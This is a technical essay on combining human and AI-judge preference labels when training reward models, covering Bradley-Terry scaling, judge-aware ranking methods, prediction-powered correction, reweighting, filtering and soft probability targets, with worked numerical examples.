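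They checked this by simulating 1,000 human comparisons and between 1,000 and 16,000 judge comparisons. The judges' contribution to the variance fell substantially as the number of judge comparisons increased, while the human contribution hardly changed.

The same limit applies to a reward model. Suppose 1,000 human labels on writing pairs split 65 to 35. The margin is 0.62 with a standard error of 0.07, an uncertainty of about 11%. Even if judge labels established that a typical coding gap is exactly four times as large, the coding margin in human units would be 2.48 with a standard error of 0.27. Only more human labels would reduce that error, and halving it would take four times as many.

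A gap of zero is an exception, because zero is the same in any unit. If the bias terms are right, more judge labels can keep making it clearer whether two chatbots are tied, even though they don't determine how large a nonzero gap is on the human scale. Zhou and colleagues give conditions under which human comparisons of just one pair of chatbots can set the unit for all of them, but the two chatbots in that pair must have different scores.

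Near-ties therefore make a poor anchor set for setting the scale. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the relative error in a human margin for a given number of labels is smallest when about 92% of people agree. Each label on such a pair carries about five times as much information about the scale as a label on a pair where 65% agree. This assumes that people's β is the same on clear and close pairs, which the Dutch railway survey gave reason to doubt.

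### Consensus, sensitivity and disagreement

A panel can contain several judges with different tastes and no agreed list of features to explain them. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, abbreviated HJA, infer the lines of disagreement from the verdicts themselves. With one line of disagreement, judge k's log-odds for response i over response j are

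γ_k · (μ_i − μ_j) + U_k · (V_i − V_j)

Here μ_i is the consensus score of response i, and γ_k is judge k's sensitivity to the consensus. V_i is the position of response i along the line of disagreement, and U_k is how far judge k leans in that direction. To make these quantities unique, HJA requires the sensitivities to average 1, the leanings to sum to zero across judges, and the positions to be uncorrelated with the consensus scores. The consensus is therefore the plain average of the judges' scores.

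Yu and colleagues illustrate the model with three answers to a coding question. Answer A works but is curt, B reads well but fails because of a hidden bug, and C is unfinished. The three judges, one coding expert and two generalists, all have a sensitivity of 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Expert's deviation | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Expert's score | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
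| Each generalist's deviation | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Each generalist's score | −0.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 |

The expert scores A half a point above B and picks A 62% of the time. The generalists score A 1.75 points below B and pick A 15% of the time. If each judge supplies a third of the labels, A wins only 31% of its comparisons with B, so a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks B, the buggy answer, first. Adding more labels in the same proportions reduces the statistical uncertainty in that ranking but doesn't correct it.

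Giving each judge its own sensitivity doesn't recover the expert's ranking, which is A, B, C. Multiplying one set of scores by a positive number keeps its order, and multiplying by a negative number reverses it. The generalists' order is B, A, C, so the only other order available is C, A, B.

HJA can represent all three judges, but its consensus also puts B first because two of the three judges do. It adds a separate list of scores for the expert, but the developer has to decide to use that list. If the expert were a crowd of people and the generalists were two AI judges, the fit would not identify the crowd's scores as the target.

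Yu and colleagues used four collections of judge verdicts to compare HJA with pooling and with an earlier method that has sensitivities but no disagreement term. The table shows how often each method predicted held-out verdicts correctly.

| Dataset | Pooled | Sensitivities only | HJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 58% | 58% | 65% |
| MT-Bench | 70% | 70% | 76% |
| UltraFeedback | 61% | 62% | 70% |
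| In-house collection | 61% | 61% | 62% |

Sensitivities alone added almost nothing, partly because rescaling margins doesn't change accuracy. The gains from the disagreement term show that judges also differ in direction, at least on the three public datasets.

HJA still performs poorly when a biased source is very large. In a stress test, Yu and colleagues added a source that always favored a fixed group of chatbots and supplied about as many comparisons as the whole original panel. They then measured the rank correlation between the chatbot rankings before and after adding it, which is 1 if the order doesn't change. With HJA, the correlation fell to 0.17 on Chatbot Arena, 0.23 on MT-Bench and 0.62 on UltraFeedback. With pooling, it fell to 0.03, −0.11 and −0.26. On the in-house collection, it was near −0.33 for every method. An AI judge that supplies about half of the labels in a mixed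 training set would be about as large, relative to the other sources, as the one in this test.

A highly sensitive judge isn't necessarily reliable. In the Chatbot Arena data, the judge GLM-4.5-Air was unusually sensitive to the consensus but also had unusually large disagreements with it. It could shift the ranking more than any steadier judge could, in directions the rest of the panel didn't share.

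### Letting human labels set the judges' weight

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) extends HJA's decomposition with a human target and a term for display order. The display-order term adds b_k to judge k's log-odds for response i when i is shown first and subtracts b_k when i is shown second.

Lee and colleagues corrected for position bias by averaging the probabilities from both orders, but Cai and colleagues point out that such averages generally don't fit a single set of Bradley-Terry scores. With a position bias of b_k = 2, a response with a true advantage of 1 wins 95% of the time in one order and 27% in the other. The average, 61%, corresponds to a margin of only 0.45. A true advantage of 2 gives an average of 74% and a margin of 1.05. Averaging removes the preference for one position but shrinks the margins, and it shrinks small ones proportionally more. Estimating b_k as a separate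 parameter recovers the original gaps.

DIAL then assumes that the human scores are a multiple of the judges' consensus, or optionally a mixture of the consensus and the lines of disagreement. It minimizes

human loss + λ · judge loss

where each loss is an average over its own comparisons, and λ here is the weight on the judges rather than the penalty used in reinforcement learning. At λ = 0, only human labels count. As λ grows without limit, the judges' labels alone fix the consensus, and the human labels only set its scale. For values in between, human labels can also change the consensus itself. To choose λ, DIAL estimates how well each candidate would predict a human comparison left out of the fit, using a formula that avoids refitting the model thousands of times.

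The best λ depends on how many human labels there are. With 20 chatbots, a fit to human labels alone has 19 parameters to estimate, while a fit anchored to the judges' consensus has one. Cai and colleagues show that, with n human comparisons, the expected excess loss is roughly 19/(2n) for the human-only fit and 1/(2n) plus a fixed penalty for the anchored fit. The penalty arises because the judges' consensus differs from the human ranking. If it is 0.01 per comparison, anchoring helps up to about 900 human comparisons and hurts after that.

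The results on Chatbot Arena fit this account. Cai and colleagues collected verdicts from 21 AI judges in both display orders. With all the verdicts, both the anchored and the adaptive versions agreed well with held-out human rankings, even with few human labels. The human-only fit failed to produce finite scores in some trials with fewer than 800 labels. With only 2,000 judge verdicts, the anchored version hardly improved as human labels increased, while the adaptive version kept improving.

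### From ranking chatbots to scoring responses

ANCHOR, HJA and DIAL were all built to rank a limited set of chatbots. Their experiments evaluate rankings, chatbot scores and predictions of held-out verdicts. None of them trains a reward model, so they provide no evidence yet that the methods would improve one.

ANCHOR's correction does not transfer automatically to reward models. ANCHOR can separate a judge's scale c_m from its bias ψ_m because each chatbot has a single score, while the length and style of its answers vary. A reward model's score r, like the bias, depends on the response itself, so the judge's labels determine only the sum c · r + ψ. If ψ is an unrestricted neural network, it can absorb any difference between c · r and the judge's preferences, and in the ideal fit the judge's labels don't constrain r at all. The developer therefore has to limit ψ to a few features, such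 as length and the amount of formatting, and any bias outside those features ends up in the reward.

HJA keeps one score per item for each judge, so it cannot score a response that no judge has compared unless a network replaces the table of scores. It also needs several judges to be useful. With only a crowd and one AI judge, a consensus plus one dimension of disagreement can reproduce any two lists of scores, so HJA amounts to fitting each source separately. Its consensus would be the average of the two lists. On the pairs where people's margin for A is 0.62 and the judge's is −2.94, that average is −1.16, which favors the judge's choice.

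The Chatbot Arena votes also included an average of about 2,300 human comparisons for each of the 20 chatbots, whereas reward-model data usually has one per response.

### The prediction-powered correction

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, combines a large set of machine labels with a small set of human ones. It uses the human labels to measure and subtract the machine's error, without trying to describe the judge. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, applied it to search engines. Human annotators checked the top results of 30 queries, and Claude 3 Sonnet judged 60,000 more queries. Combining the two reduced the standard error of a common quality measure from 4.45 to 3.50, roughly what 48 human-checked queries would have achieved alone. Using only 3,000 of the machine-judged queries gave nearly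 the same precision as using all 60,000.

The same idea gives a loss for a reward model. Suppose an AI judge has labeled all N training pairs and people have also labeled a random sample of n of them, the anchor set. The corrected loss is

average judge-label loss over all N pairs + average over the anchor set of (human-label loss − judge-label loss)

For any fixed reward model, the judge-label loss on a random anchor set has the same expected value as the judge-label loss on all pairs, so the two cancel in expectation and leave the expected human-label loss. Minimizing this expected loss therefore gives the reward that unlimited human labels would produce, with the right margins as well as the right winners. The correction does not require estimating β_J or listing the judge's biases.

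Writing out the log loss shows how the correction acts. If m is the margin for response A, and y is 1 when the labeler picked A and 0 otherwise, the loss for one pair is

log(1 + e^m) − y · m

The first part of the loss is the same for both labelers, so the human loss minus the judge loss is (y_judge − y_human) · m. This correction is zero when the labels agree. When they disagree, training on it moves the margin toward the human choice, with a gradient that is constant in m.

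Suppose people choose A 65% of the time and the judge chooses it 95% of the time. The judge's labels alone give an expected loss of log(1 + e^m) − 0.95m, and the correction adds 0.30m. The total is log(1 + e^m) − 0.65m, which is lowest at m = 0.62, the human margin. If the judge chose A 5% of the time, the correction would be −0.60m and the minimum would still be at 0.62.

The anchor set has to come from the same mix of prompts and responses as the other pairs, and Divekar warns that drift between the two can degrade the correction. If a developer sends only the hardest pairs to people, the judge terms no longer cancel. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) handles uneven selection by dividing each human-labeled pair's contribution by its probability of selection. A pair with a 1% chance of selection then counts a hundred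 times as much as one certain to be selected.

A correction that is right on average can still be imprecise. In the 65% and 95% example, if the two labels vary independently, the human-minus-judge difference is noisier than the human label alone, so the corrected estimate is worse than one that uses only the anchor set's human labels. Sargent and colleagues therefore multiply the judge's terms by a weight for each pair of chatbots, fitted to the data. The judge terms still cancel at any weight, and with the best weights the estimate is at least as precise in large samples as one from human labels alone.

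The gain from adding judge labels depends on their correlation with individual human labels. For a single win rate, even unlimited judge labels can reduce the variance by at most the square of that correlation. The judges that matched 68% of Arena votes would have a correlation of about 0.36 if each side won half the time. The variance would then fall by at most 13%, so 1,000 human votes plus judge labels would be as precise as at most about 1,150 human votes alone. On the pairs where Xu and Sun found a correlation of 0.18, the equivalent would be at most about 1,030 votes.

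The published uses of this correction for chatbots also produce rankings. In *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024) used it to correct each chatbot's win rate and give each chatbot a set of plausible ranks. Sargent and colleagues corrected the equations that determine a fixed set of Bradley-Terry scores, and Divekar evaluated whole search systems.

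### When the corrected loss has no minimum

The cancellation holds for a fixed reward model, but training picks the model that minimizes the loss on one particular anchor set. A network flexible enough to set the margin of a single pair can exploit the correction term.

Suppose there are 100,000 judge-labeled pairs and 1,000 of them form the anchor set. On one anchor pair, the person picked A and the judge picked B. If the reward model scores A above B by a margin of m, the pair adds log(1 + e^m) / 100,000 to the judge part of the loss and −m / 1,000 to the correction. For large m, the total is about −0.00099m, which falls without bound as m grows because the judge term rises only a hundredth as fast as the correction falls.

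The margins don't have to be large when there are many such pairs. If the labels disagree on 320 of the 1,000 anchor pairs, a margin of 3.1 toward the human choice on each of them lowers the loss by almost 1. A model that gives every response the same score has an expected loss of only 0.693, so memorizing those 320 pairs would lower the training loss more than predicting every label perfectly would. The ordinary log loss is never negative, so a negative training loss is a sign that the model has started memorizing these pairs.

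A small anchor set can cause the same failure without any memorization. Suppose the judge chooses A in 95% of all pairs of one kind. In an anchor sample of 20 such pairs, people choose A every time and the judge chooses it 18 times. The corrected win rate is 95% + 100% − 90% = 105%. No margin produces a probability above 1, so the loss again falls without limit as the margin grows.

Rankings are much less exposed to this problem. A win rate corrected to 105% is odd but still finite, and a chatbot's Bradley-Terry score depends on thousands of comparisons, so it can't be adjusted to fit just one pair. Sargent and colleagues' guarantees also apply to bounded solutions, and an unrestricted network's margins would not stay bounded.

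Early stopping or a penalty on large weights would keep a reward model's margins finite. But the scale of the rewards would then depend partly on when training stopped or how strong the penalty was, which is a problem for a method meant to restore the human scale.

A safer design would let the correction change only a few numbers. A developer could train a reward model on the judge's labels, freeze it, and use the corrected loss to fit one multiplier for its scores and one added weight for each suspected bias. In the example with accuracy and length, the judge's reward is 1.8 × accuracy + 2.4 × length. A multiplier of 0.56 and a length weight of −1.33 reduce it to roughly accuracy alone. A correction with only two fitted numbers can memorize very little of 1,000 anchor pairs. This design resembles DIAL's anchored version and has the same weakness. A bias that the added weights don't cover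 will stay in the reward however many human labels the developer collects.

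## Reweighting the sources

A developer can reduce a judge's influence without estimating its biases by multiplying its part of the loss by a number below 1. A dataset weight is one such number for every pair from a source, while an example weight is a separate number for each pair. With weights w_i, training minimizes

Σ w_i · loss_i

Plain pooling sets every weight to 1. Developers can also apply dataset weights through sampling. Training on each human pair three times as often has the same average effect on the loss as a weight of 3, and keeping a random third of the judge's pairs has the same average effect as a weight of 1/3.

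### Equal influence for both sources

Under plain pooling with small gaps, the judge's share of the learned direction is n_J β_J / (n_J β_J + n_H β_H). A dataset weight ω_s multiplies each source's term, so the share becomes

ω_J n_J β_J / (ω_J n_J β_J + ω_H n_H β_H)

The two sources have equal influence when each weight is proportional to 1 / (n_s β_s). Balancing only the label counts would still give the more consistent source more influence.

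The table uses the earlier example, where the crowd's preferences depend only on accuracy (β = 1), the judge's depend only on length (β = 3), and each supplies the same number of labels. The weight on human labels stays at 1.

| Judge's weight | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Judge's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 75% |
| 1/3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 1/12 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 20% |

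If the judge supplied ten times as many labels as the crowd, equal influence would require a weight of 1/30. This calculation depends on an accurate estimate of β_J. If the true ratio were 4 instead of 3, then with equal numbers of labels, a weight of 1/3 would leave the judge with 57% of the influence.

Reweighting also works alongside a separate temperature for each dataset. With the correct β_J in the loss, the judge's share of influence depends on β_J², so equal influence requires weights proportional to 1 / (n_s β_s²), or 1/9 for the judge in this example. The reward then gives accuracy and length a weight of 0.5 each, halfway between the two sources' tastes on the human scale. A developer can therefore set the scale with the temperature and, separately, the influence with the weight. The right share for the judge depends on the developer's goal. A developer who wants to predict human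 preferences would give less than 50% to a judge with different tastes, and one who trusts the judge's taste might give it more.

### What a dataset weight leaves unchanged

A dataset weight multiplies the loss on every label from a source by the same number, so the source's win rates stay the same. If the crowd again labels only writing prompts and the judge only coding prompts, the judge's loss on coding is lowest at a margin of 2.94 whether its weight is 1, 1/3 or 1/100. A flexible network trained to the lowest loss therefore ends up with margins of 0.62 on writing and 2.94 on coding at any positive weight.

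Weights do matter earlier in training. When all margins are near zero, the gradient on each margin is proportional to the weight times the win rate's distance from 50%, which is 15 points for the crowd and 45 for the judge. With a weight of 1/3 on the judge, both margins start growing at the same rate. The writing margin then levels off at 0.62 while the coding margin keeps rising. Stopping early therefore gives more similar scales, though how similar depends on when training stops.

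If both sources label the same pairs, weights change the fitted margin even when the model reaches the lowest possible loss. With equal numbers of labels and a weight of 1/3 on the judge, the average win rate falls from 80% to 72.5% and the margin from 1.39 to 0.97. Only a weight of zero on the judge brings the margin down to 0.62, the value from human labels alone. Reweighting also still leaves small gaps stretched more than large ones. In the earlier example with β values of 1 and 4, a weight of 1/4 on the judge reduces the multiplier for tiny gaps from 2.5 to 1.6, but a gap of 4 is stretched by only about 6%.

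### Why weights can fade in large networks

These calculations assume that some labels conflict, so that the weights determine the compromise. A large network may be able to fit every training label, which leaves no compromise to make. Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested this case with classifiers in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, starting from a theoretical result about linear classifiers on data that a straight boundary can separate perfectly. With the log loss, no finite set of parameters is best for such data, and long training moves the boundary toward the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. That boundary depends on where the training points lie, so weighting or repeating points does not move it.

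Byrd and Lipton trained a network to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 images of each, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes over the data there was no clear relation between the weights and the share of images classified as dogs. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. The result held when they flipped 5% of the labels, because the network could fit the flipped labels too.

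Byrd and Lipton got a similar result when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognize paraphrases. With the more extreme weights, the share of sentence pairs classified as paraphrases took over 100 passes through the training data to settle, while developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, a 2025 replication on images, also found that the effect of weighting faded with long training. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) give a theoretical account of the fading in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

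Mixed preference data resembles the label-flip experiment. Most pairs have one hard label, so a large enough network could memorize the 35% of human choices that disagree with the majority as well as the 65% that agree. While the network still treats similar pairs alike, their labels conflict, so the source weights matter much more than they do once it has memorized each pair.

L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, restores some of the effect of reweighting because it stops the network from fitting every label with an ever larger margin. The size of the effect depends on the strength of the penalty. Suppose the loss on a single hard-labeled pair includes a penalty of c·m²/2 on its margin m. With c = 0.1, reducing the pair's weight from 1 to 1/3 lowers the margin that minimizes the loss by 42%, from 1.63 to 0.94. With c = 0.01, the same change lowers it by 25%, from 3.36 to 2.51.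 For this reason, Byrd and Lipton object that developers have no principled way to choose a penalty that produces the intended weighting. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not restore the effect in their experiments, and they note that it does not penalize large parameters.

Removing data had a lasting effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. When they dropped some images of one class, the trained networks favored the other class, and weighting the loss did not correct this. The effect of oversampling human pairs should therefore fade as the effect of weights does, since oversampling adds no new points. Discarding some of the judge's pairs should have a more lasting effect, but it loses the information in them. Both predictions are extrapolations, because the experiments used class labels rather than mixtures of label sources.

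Reward models often train for only one pass, and weights should still matter in that regime. The experiments below fit it.

### Dataset weights learned from a validation set

A developer who can't estimate β_J can instead choose weights by testing them. The usual method nests one optimization inside another. The inner optimization trains a reward model on the weighted data, and the outer one adjusts the weights to lower that model's loss on a small set of trusted labels.

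Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DORM*, learned one weight for each of five datasets. They started from estimated weights that were higher where the reward model was uncertain and lower where its predictions disagreed with the labels. They then adjusted the weights on 3,500 validation examples, with a penalty for moving far from the estimates.

| Dataset | Source | Weight at start | Weight at end |
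|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | People | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Magpie-Qwen | AI-generated | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| OpenAssistant2 | People | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The largest and smallest weights in this table both belong to human-labeled data, so using one weight for all human labels and another for all AI labels would have missed much of what the method learned. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 85.3% without weighting to 90.2% with it. However, the loss was a squared error on graded ratings, so the weights do not correct for differences in β between sources of picks. The starting estimates could also give human labels lower weights in a mixed dataset where most labels come from an AI judge, because the model's predictions will tend to differ from the human labels.

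### Example weights learned by Driss and colleagues

In the study closest to this problem, Driss and colleagues learned a weight for each training pair and tested the method on a mixture of human and AI labels. They trained the small open language model Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) as the reward model for one pass with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

The weights are learned from a target set, a small collection of trusted pairs from the domain the developer cares about. For the mixture, the target was Expert, a filtered subset of Arena votes on sophisticated, specialized prompts. Driss and colleagues used 3,000 of these pairs to learn the weights and kept 547 for testing. They used a separate set of 100 pairs to decide when to stop training.

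All the weights start at 1. The method then computes how a small change in each weight would change the loss on the target set after training, a quantity called the metagradient. A single training step moves the network's parameters by −η · Σ w_i g_i, where η is the step size and g_i is the gradient of the loss on pair i. If G is the gradient of the target loss, a small increase in w_i changes the target loss by −η · (G · g_i) per unit of weight. The method raises the weights of pairs whose gradients point in the same direction as G and lowers the weights of those that point the opposite way.

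A change in an early training step affects every later step, so the calculation has to work backward through the whole run. To save time, Driss and colleagues usually split the run into 10 or 20 segments. They computed the metagradient through one segment, updated the weights, and went on to the next. They set any negative weight to zero. At the end of a run, they kept the weights, reset the network and started again. Updating after every training step, as some earlier methods do, gave much worse results.

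The test mixture contained 45,000 pairs labeled by humans and 110,000 other pairs labeled by Gemini 3 Flash, which matched about 68% of users' votes. If Gemini were 2.4 times as consistent as the crowd (the rough ratio from AlpacaFarm), the share formula would give it 85% of the influence in an unweighted mixture. Giving the two sources equal influence would then require a weight of 0.17 on Gemini's pairs.

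Without learned weights, the reward model trained only on human labels had the lowest loss on the test pairs. The model trained only on Gemini labels had a high loss, and the model trained on both fell in between, so adding 110,000 AI labels to the human labels made the model worse. With learned weights, the Gemini-only model's loss was much closer to the human-only model's, and the model trained on both had the lowest loss of all.

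Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, also found, in a different setting, that unweighted mixing does not beat the better source. They spent a fixed $13,000 on human and AI preference data and trained language models on it with direct preference optimization. For helpfulness data, they estimated that a human example cost $1.30 and an AI-generated one about one cent. Even when 99% of the money went to human data, there were about 1.3 AI examples for every human one, and the share formula with a ratio of 2.4 would give the AI labels about 76% of the influence. For one model trained to summarize, every mixture won between 52% and 56% of comparisons, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for AI data alone. An AI judge decided the comparisons, which may have favored the AI data.

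Learned example weights can keep some examples from a dataset and drop others, which a dataset weight can't. Driss and colleagues analyze a simplified regression in which half of the training labels have a small systematic error, as a judge's labels might. Neither more data nor fine-tuning on a small target set removes the resulting error. If the weights select the best subset for the target, they keep correctly labeled examples, and the error vanishes as the data grow. The proof assumes a perfect search over subsets, which the actual method only approximates.

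The main weakness of learning a separate weight for each pair is overfitting. The mixture had 155,000 weights and only 3,000 target pairs to learn them from. In a run on 155,577 human-labeled pairs, the first few updates lowered the test loss, but later ones mostly fitted the target set. Driss and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that computes each weight from a numerical representation of the prompt and responses. It has 4,609 parameters regardless of dataset size. On human pairs plus some science and coding pairs, it did about as well as separate weights, and it improved models with up to 7 billion parameters without being relearned. They did not report results for this rule on the Gemini mixture.

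The paper also compares the learned weights on ordinary users' examples with those on 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or as adversarial. The weights on the flagged examples fell during training. The paper gives no such breakdown for human and Gemini labels. The improvement could come from lowering Gemini's weight overall, from picking out its better labels, or from changing the scale of the margins.

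### Better order or better scale?

Driss and colleagues compare the mixtures by log loss and do not report their accuracy. Log loss rises when a reward model ranks responses wrongly and also when its margins are too large or too small. The table shows how these two kinds of error can produce the same loss in a reward model that is equally confident on every pair.

| Accuracy | Confidence | Log loss |
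|---|---|---|
| 62% | 62% | 0.664 |
| 68% | 80% | 0.667 |
| 68% | 68% | 0.627 |
| 76% | 76% | 0.551 |

On a separate target of science, math and coding pairs, a model trained on unweighted human votes had a loss of 0.6631, and learned weights lowered it to 0.5572. The starting loss could come from either a calibrated model that ranks 62% of pairs correctly or an overconfident one that ranks 68% correctly. Rescaling the overconfident model's margins would lower its loss by 0.04 without changing any rankings.

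A scale effect is quite possible in the Gemini mixture. Example weights can change a source's win rate because, unlike dataset weights, they can differ between labels on similar pairs. If the judge picks A in 95 of 100 similar pairs, giving the five labels for B about ten times the weight of the others lowers the effective win rate to 65% and the margin to 0.62. Such weights would fit a target set of human votes better. If the judge picked A every time, no choice of weights on those pairs could lower the win rate.

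Reweighting has had mixed effects on accuracy. In the five-dataset experiment, it raised accuracy by about five points, so the weights improved the rankings. In the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, reweighting human datasets halved the calibration error but left accuracy almost unchanged. Using Arena's human votes, Driss and colleagues also learned weights to rank chatbots by their average reward, and the rank correlation with the human ranking rose from 0.541 to 0.625. Average rewards across prompts depend on the scale of the rewards as well as their order.

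A fairer comparison would first fit one multiplier to each reward model's scores on the target set and then compare the losses. If the gap disappeared, it came from the overall scale of the scores. Accuracy on human labels would show whether the rankings also improved, but with 547 test pairs its standard error is about two percentage points.

### Filtering as a weight of zero

Filtering, which gives some pairs a weight of zero, is often used to remove label noise and can work well when the noise is random. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang and colleagues trained two reward models together. In each batch, each model selected the pairs on which it had the lowest loss, and the other model learned only from those pairs. With 40% of the labels in HH-RLHF flipped at random, this method reached 74.4% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training. The models exchange pairs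 because a model that filters its own data tends to keep labels that agree with its mistakes. A version that filtered its own data performed worst of those they compared.

Two models trained on the same mixture may share the same mistakes, though. Suppose a batch has 200 similar pairs, half labeled by a crowd that picks A 65% of the time and half by a judge that picks A 95% of the time. The batch then has 40 labels for B, 35 from people and 5 from the judge, which make up 20% of the total. Zhang and colleagues dropped the 20% of pairs with the highest loss when they had added no noise. Here, that rule would remove every label for B, and most of the removed labels would be human. The remaining labels all favor A, so no finite margin fits them best, even though about a third of people prefer B.

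A milder filter distorts the scale in the same direction. If it removed only half of the crowd's labels for B, the crowd would seem to pick A 79% of the time, and its margin would rise from 0.62 to 1.31. Filtering by agreement therefore makes a noisy source look more consistent than it is. This is appropriate for random errors but not for differences in taste, and one label per pair isn't enough to distinguish the two.

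Dropping whole pairs because they are close does not bias the win rates on the remaining pairs. *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* reports that reward models learn better from pairs with a large gap in quality than from close ones, especially when the starting model is small. The study measured the gaps with a reward model whose scores it assumed were correct, so it doesn't cover pairs that are close because people disagree. If those pairs are dropped, the reward model has to extrapolate from clear cases to the ones its users disagree about.

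Keeping only a small share of the training pairs can also change which responses the data favor. Driss and colleagues compared learned weights with methods that score each pair by its estimated effect on the target and keep only the highest-scoring pairs. When one of these methods, TracIn, kept 10% of the human votes, the shorter response had won in 80.6% of the retained pairs, compared with 40.3% of the full set. The loss on the science and coding target was 1.739, much worse than the 0.693 that a model gets by giving every response the same score. Keeping 90% gave a loss of 0.643.

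Xu and Sun avoid this bias in statistical estimates by adding a filter to the prediction-powered correction, which keeps AI labels only in regions where they are informative about human ones. They filter the AI labels on the human-labeled sample in the same way, so the two AI terms still cancel on average. In one example, the AI predictions have no overall correlation with the truth because they are helpful for half of the cases and misleading for the other half. The best single weight is zero, but using only the helpful half lowers the variance by up to 16%. For a reward model, the equivalent would be keeping a judge's labels only on the kinds of prompt where they track people's choices, while keeping every human label. The filter has to depend on the prompt and responses alone, because a filter based on whether the two labels agree would bring back the bias.

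## Judge probabilities as soft targets

Weights and filters change how much a judge's verdict counts, but the loss still treats each remaining verdict as an outright win for one response. A language model judge also assigns a probability to each choice, and a developer can train on that probability instead. When the probabilities for two responses are close, the target is near 50%, which keeps the reward margin between them small.

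### From two next words to one target

Lee and colleagues compute a soft target by rescaling the judge's probabilities for "1" and "2" to sum to 1, then averaging over both orders of the responses. Suppose response A appears first, and the judge assigns a probability of 0.60 to "1" as its next word, 0.20 to "2" and 0.20 to all other words combined. Rescaling gives A 0.60 / 0.80, or 75%. If A gets 55% when the responses are swapped, the soft target q is the average, 65%.

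Querying the judge in both orders matters because judges favor positions. In tests on summaries, the largest of three PaLM 2 models preferred the same position in both orders on 18% of pairs, the middle one on 21% and the smallest on 56%. On those pairs, the largest model nearly always favored the first position and the other two nearly always favored the second. If a judge gives 97% to whichever response comes second, each response averages 50% over both orders. That target correctly reflects a preference that depended only on position, while a hard label from a single query would have recorded a clear win for the second response.

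Cai and colleagues showed that averaging the probabilities from the two orders also shrinks the margin when the judge does prefer one response. If the position bias adds a constant to the judge's log-odds, averaging the log-odds instead avoids this. In their example, the log-odds in the two orders are 3 and −1, which average to the true advantage of 1.

### What the loss does with a probability

The slope of the soft-target loss with respect to the margin m is

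σ(m) − q

Training raises the margin m when the model's probability is below the target q and lowers it when the probability is above q. The slope of the loss is zero at m = log(q / (1 − q)), so a target of 65% pulls the margin toward 0.62.

With a hard label, q is 1 and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. If a judge gives the same verdict on every similar pair, the loss is 0.049 at a margin of 3, 0.0025 at 6 and 0.0001 at 9. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) object to binary labels partly for this reason in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*.

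Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and ranked its pairs by their average margin across the models. They then trained a new reward model on only the 10% of pairs with the largest margins. With hard labels, the training loss quickly fell to zero while the validation loss rose, which they attribute to the model learning surface patterns. With soft labels, the training loss could not approach zero, and the model did much better on validation pairs.

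Label smoothing, which Wang and colleagues also used, produces soft labels without a judge by giving every winner the same target of 1 − α. With α = 0.1, the target margin is 2.20 on every pair. This stops the margins from growing indefinitely, but it treats close pairs and clear pairs alike.

### Soft and hard labels compared

*Constitutional AI* (2022), an early Anthropic paper on AI feedback, trained its reward model on 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labeled by people and 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labeled by a language model, which made up 57% of the total. For each harmlessness pair, the researchers showed the language model one of 16 written principles at random, such as choosing the less harmful response, and used the normalized probabilities of its two answers as the reward model's target.

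These soft labels led to much better results than hard ones, based on the researchers' qualitative impression of the finished models' responses. The researchers suspect this is because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated. People and the model labeled different kinds of prompt, so the loss never directly compared the two sources' margins.

Kim and colleagues make soft targets from graded ratings with a method called MMPO. GPT-4 had rated each response in UltraFeedback from 1 to 10, and MMPO sets the target to σ(γ · gap), where the gap is the difference between the two responses' ratings. With γ = 0.3, a gap of 1 would give a target of 57% and a gap of 9 a target of 94%. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Google's open Gemma model with direct preference optimization. The table gives its scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10. The starting model scored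 6.84.

| Training data | Hard labels | Soft targets |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (ratings by GPT-4) | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| SHP (votes on Reddit) | 6.49 | 7.23 |

Soft targets helped more on the human data, where hard labels left the model worse than it started. Kim and colleagues suggest that human preferences are noisier, so the size of each gap matters more. On RewardBench, soft targets from UltraFeedback raised accuracy from 73.0% to 75.6%.

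In MMPO, the developer chooses an inverse temperature γ, and doubling it doubles every target margin. Kim and colleagues tuned γ on validation accuracy, which depends only on the sign of the margin and so is a poor guide to its scale. When the judge's labels are mixed with human labels, a γ chosen this way could put the judge's margins on almost any scale.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) argues that matching the judge's probability is the wrong goal when training a language model directly. Its method, GDPO, uses

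−log σ((2q − 1) · m)

where q is the probability of the preferred response and m is the margin that direct preference optimization derives from the language model. The multiplier is 0.9 for a target of 95%, 0.3 for 65% and 0 for 50%. Ties have no effect on training, while an ordinary soft target of 50% pushes the margin toward zero.

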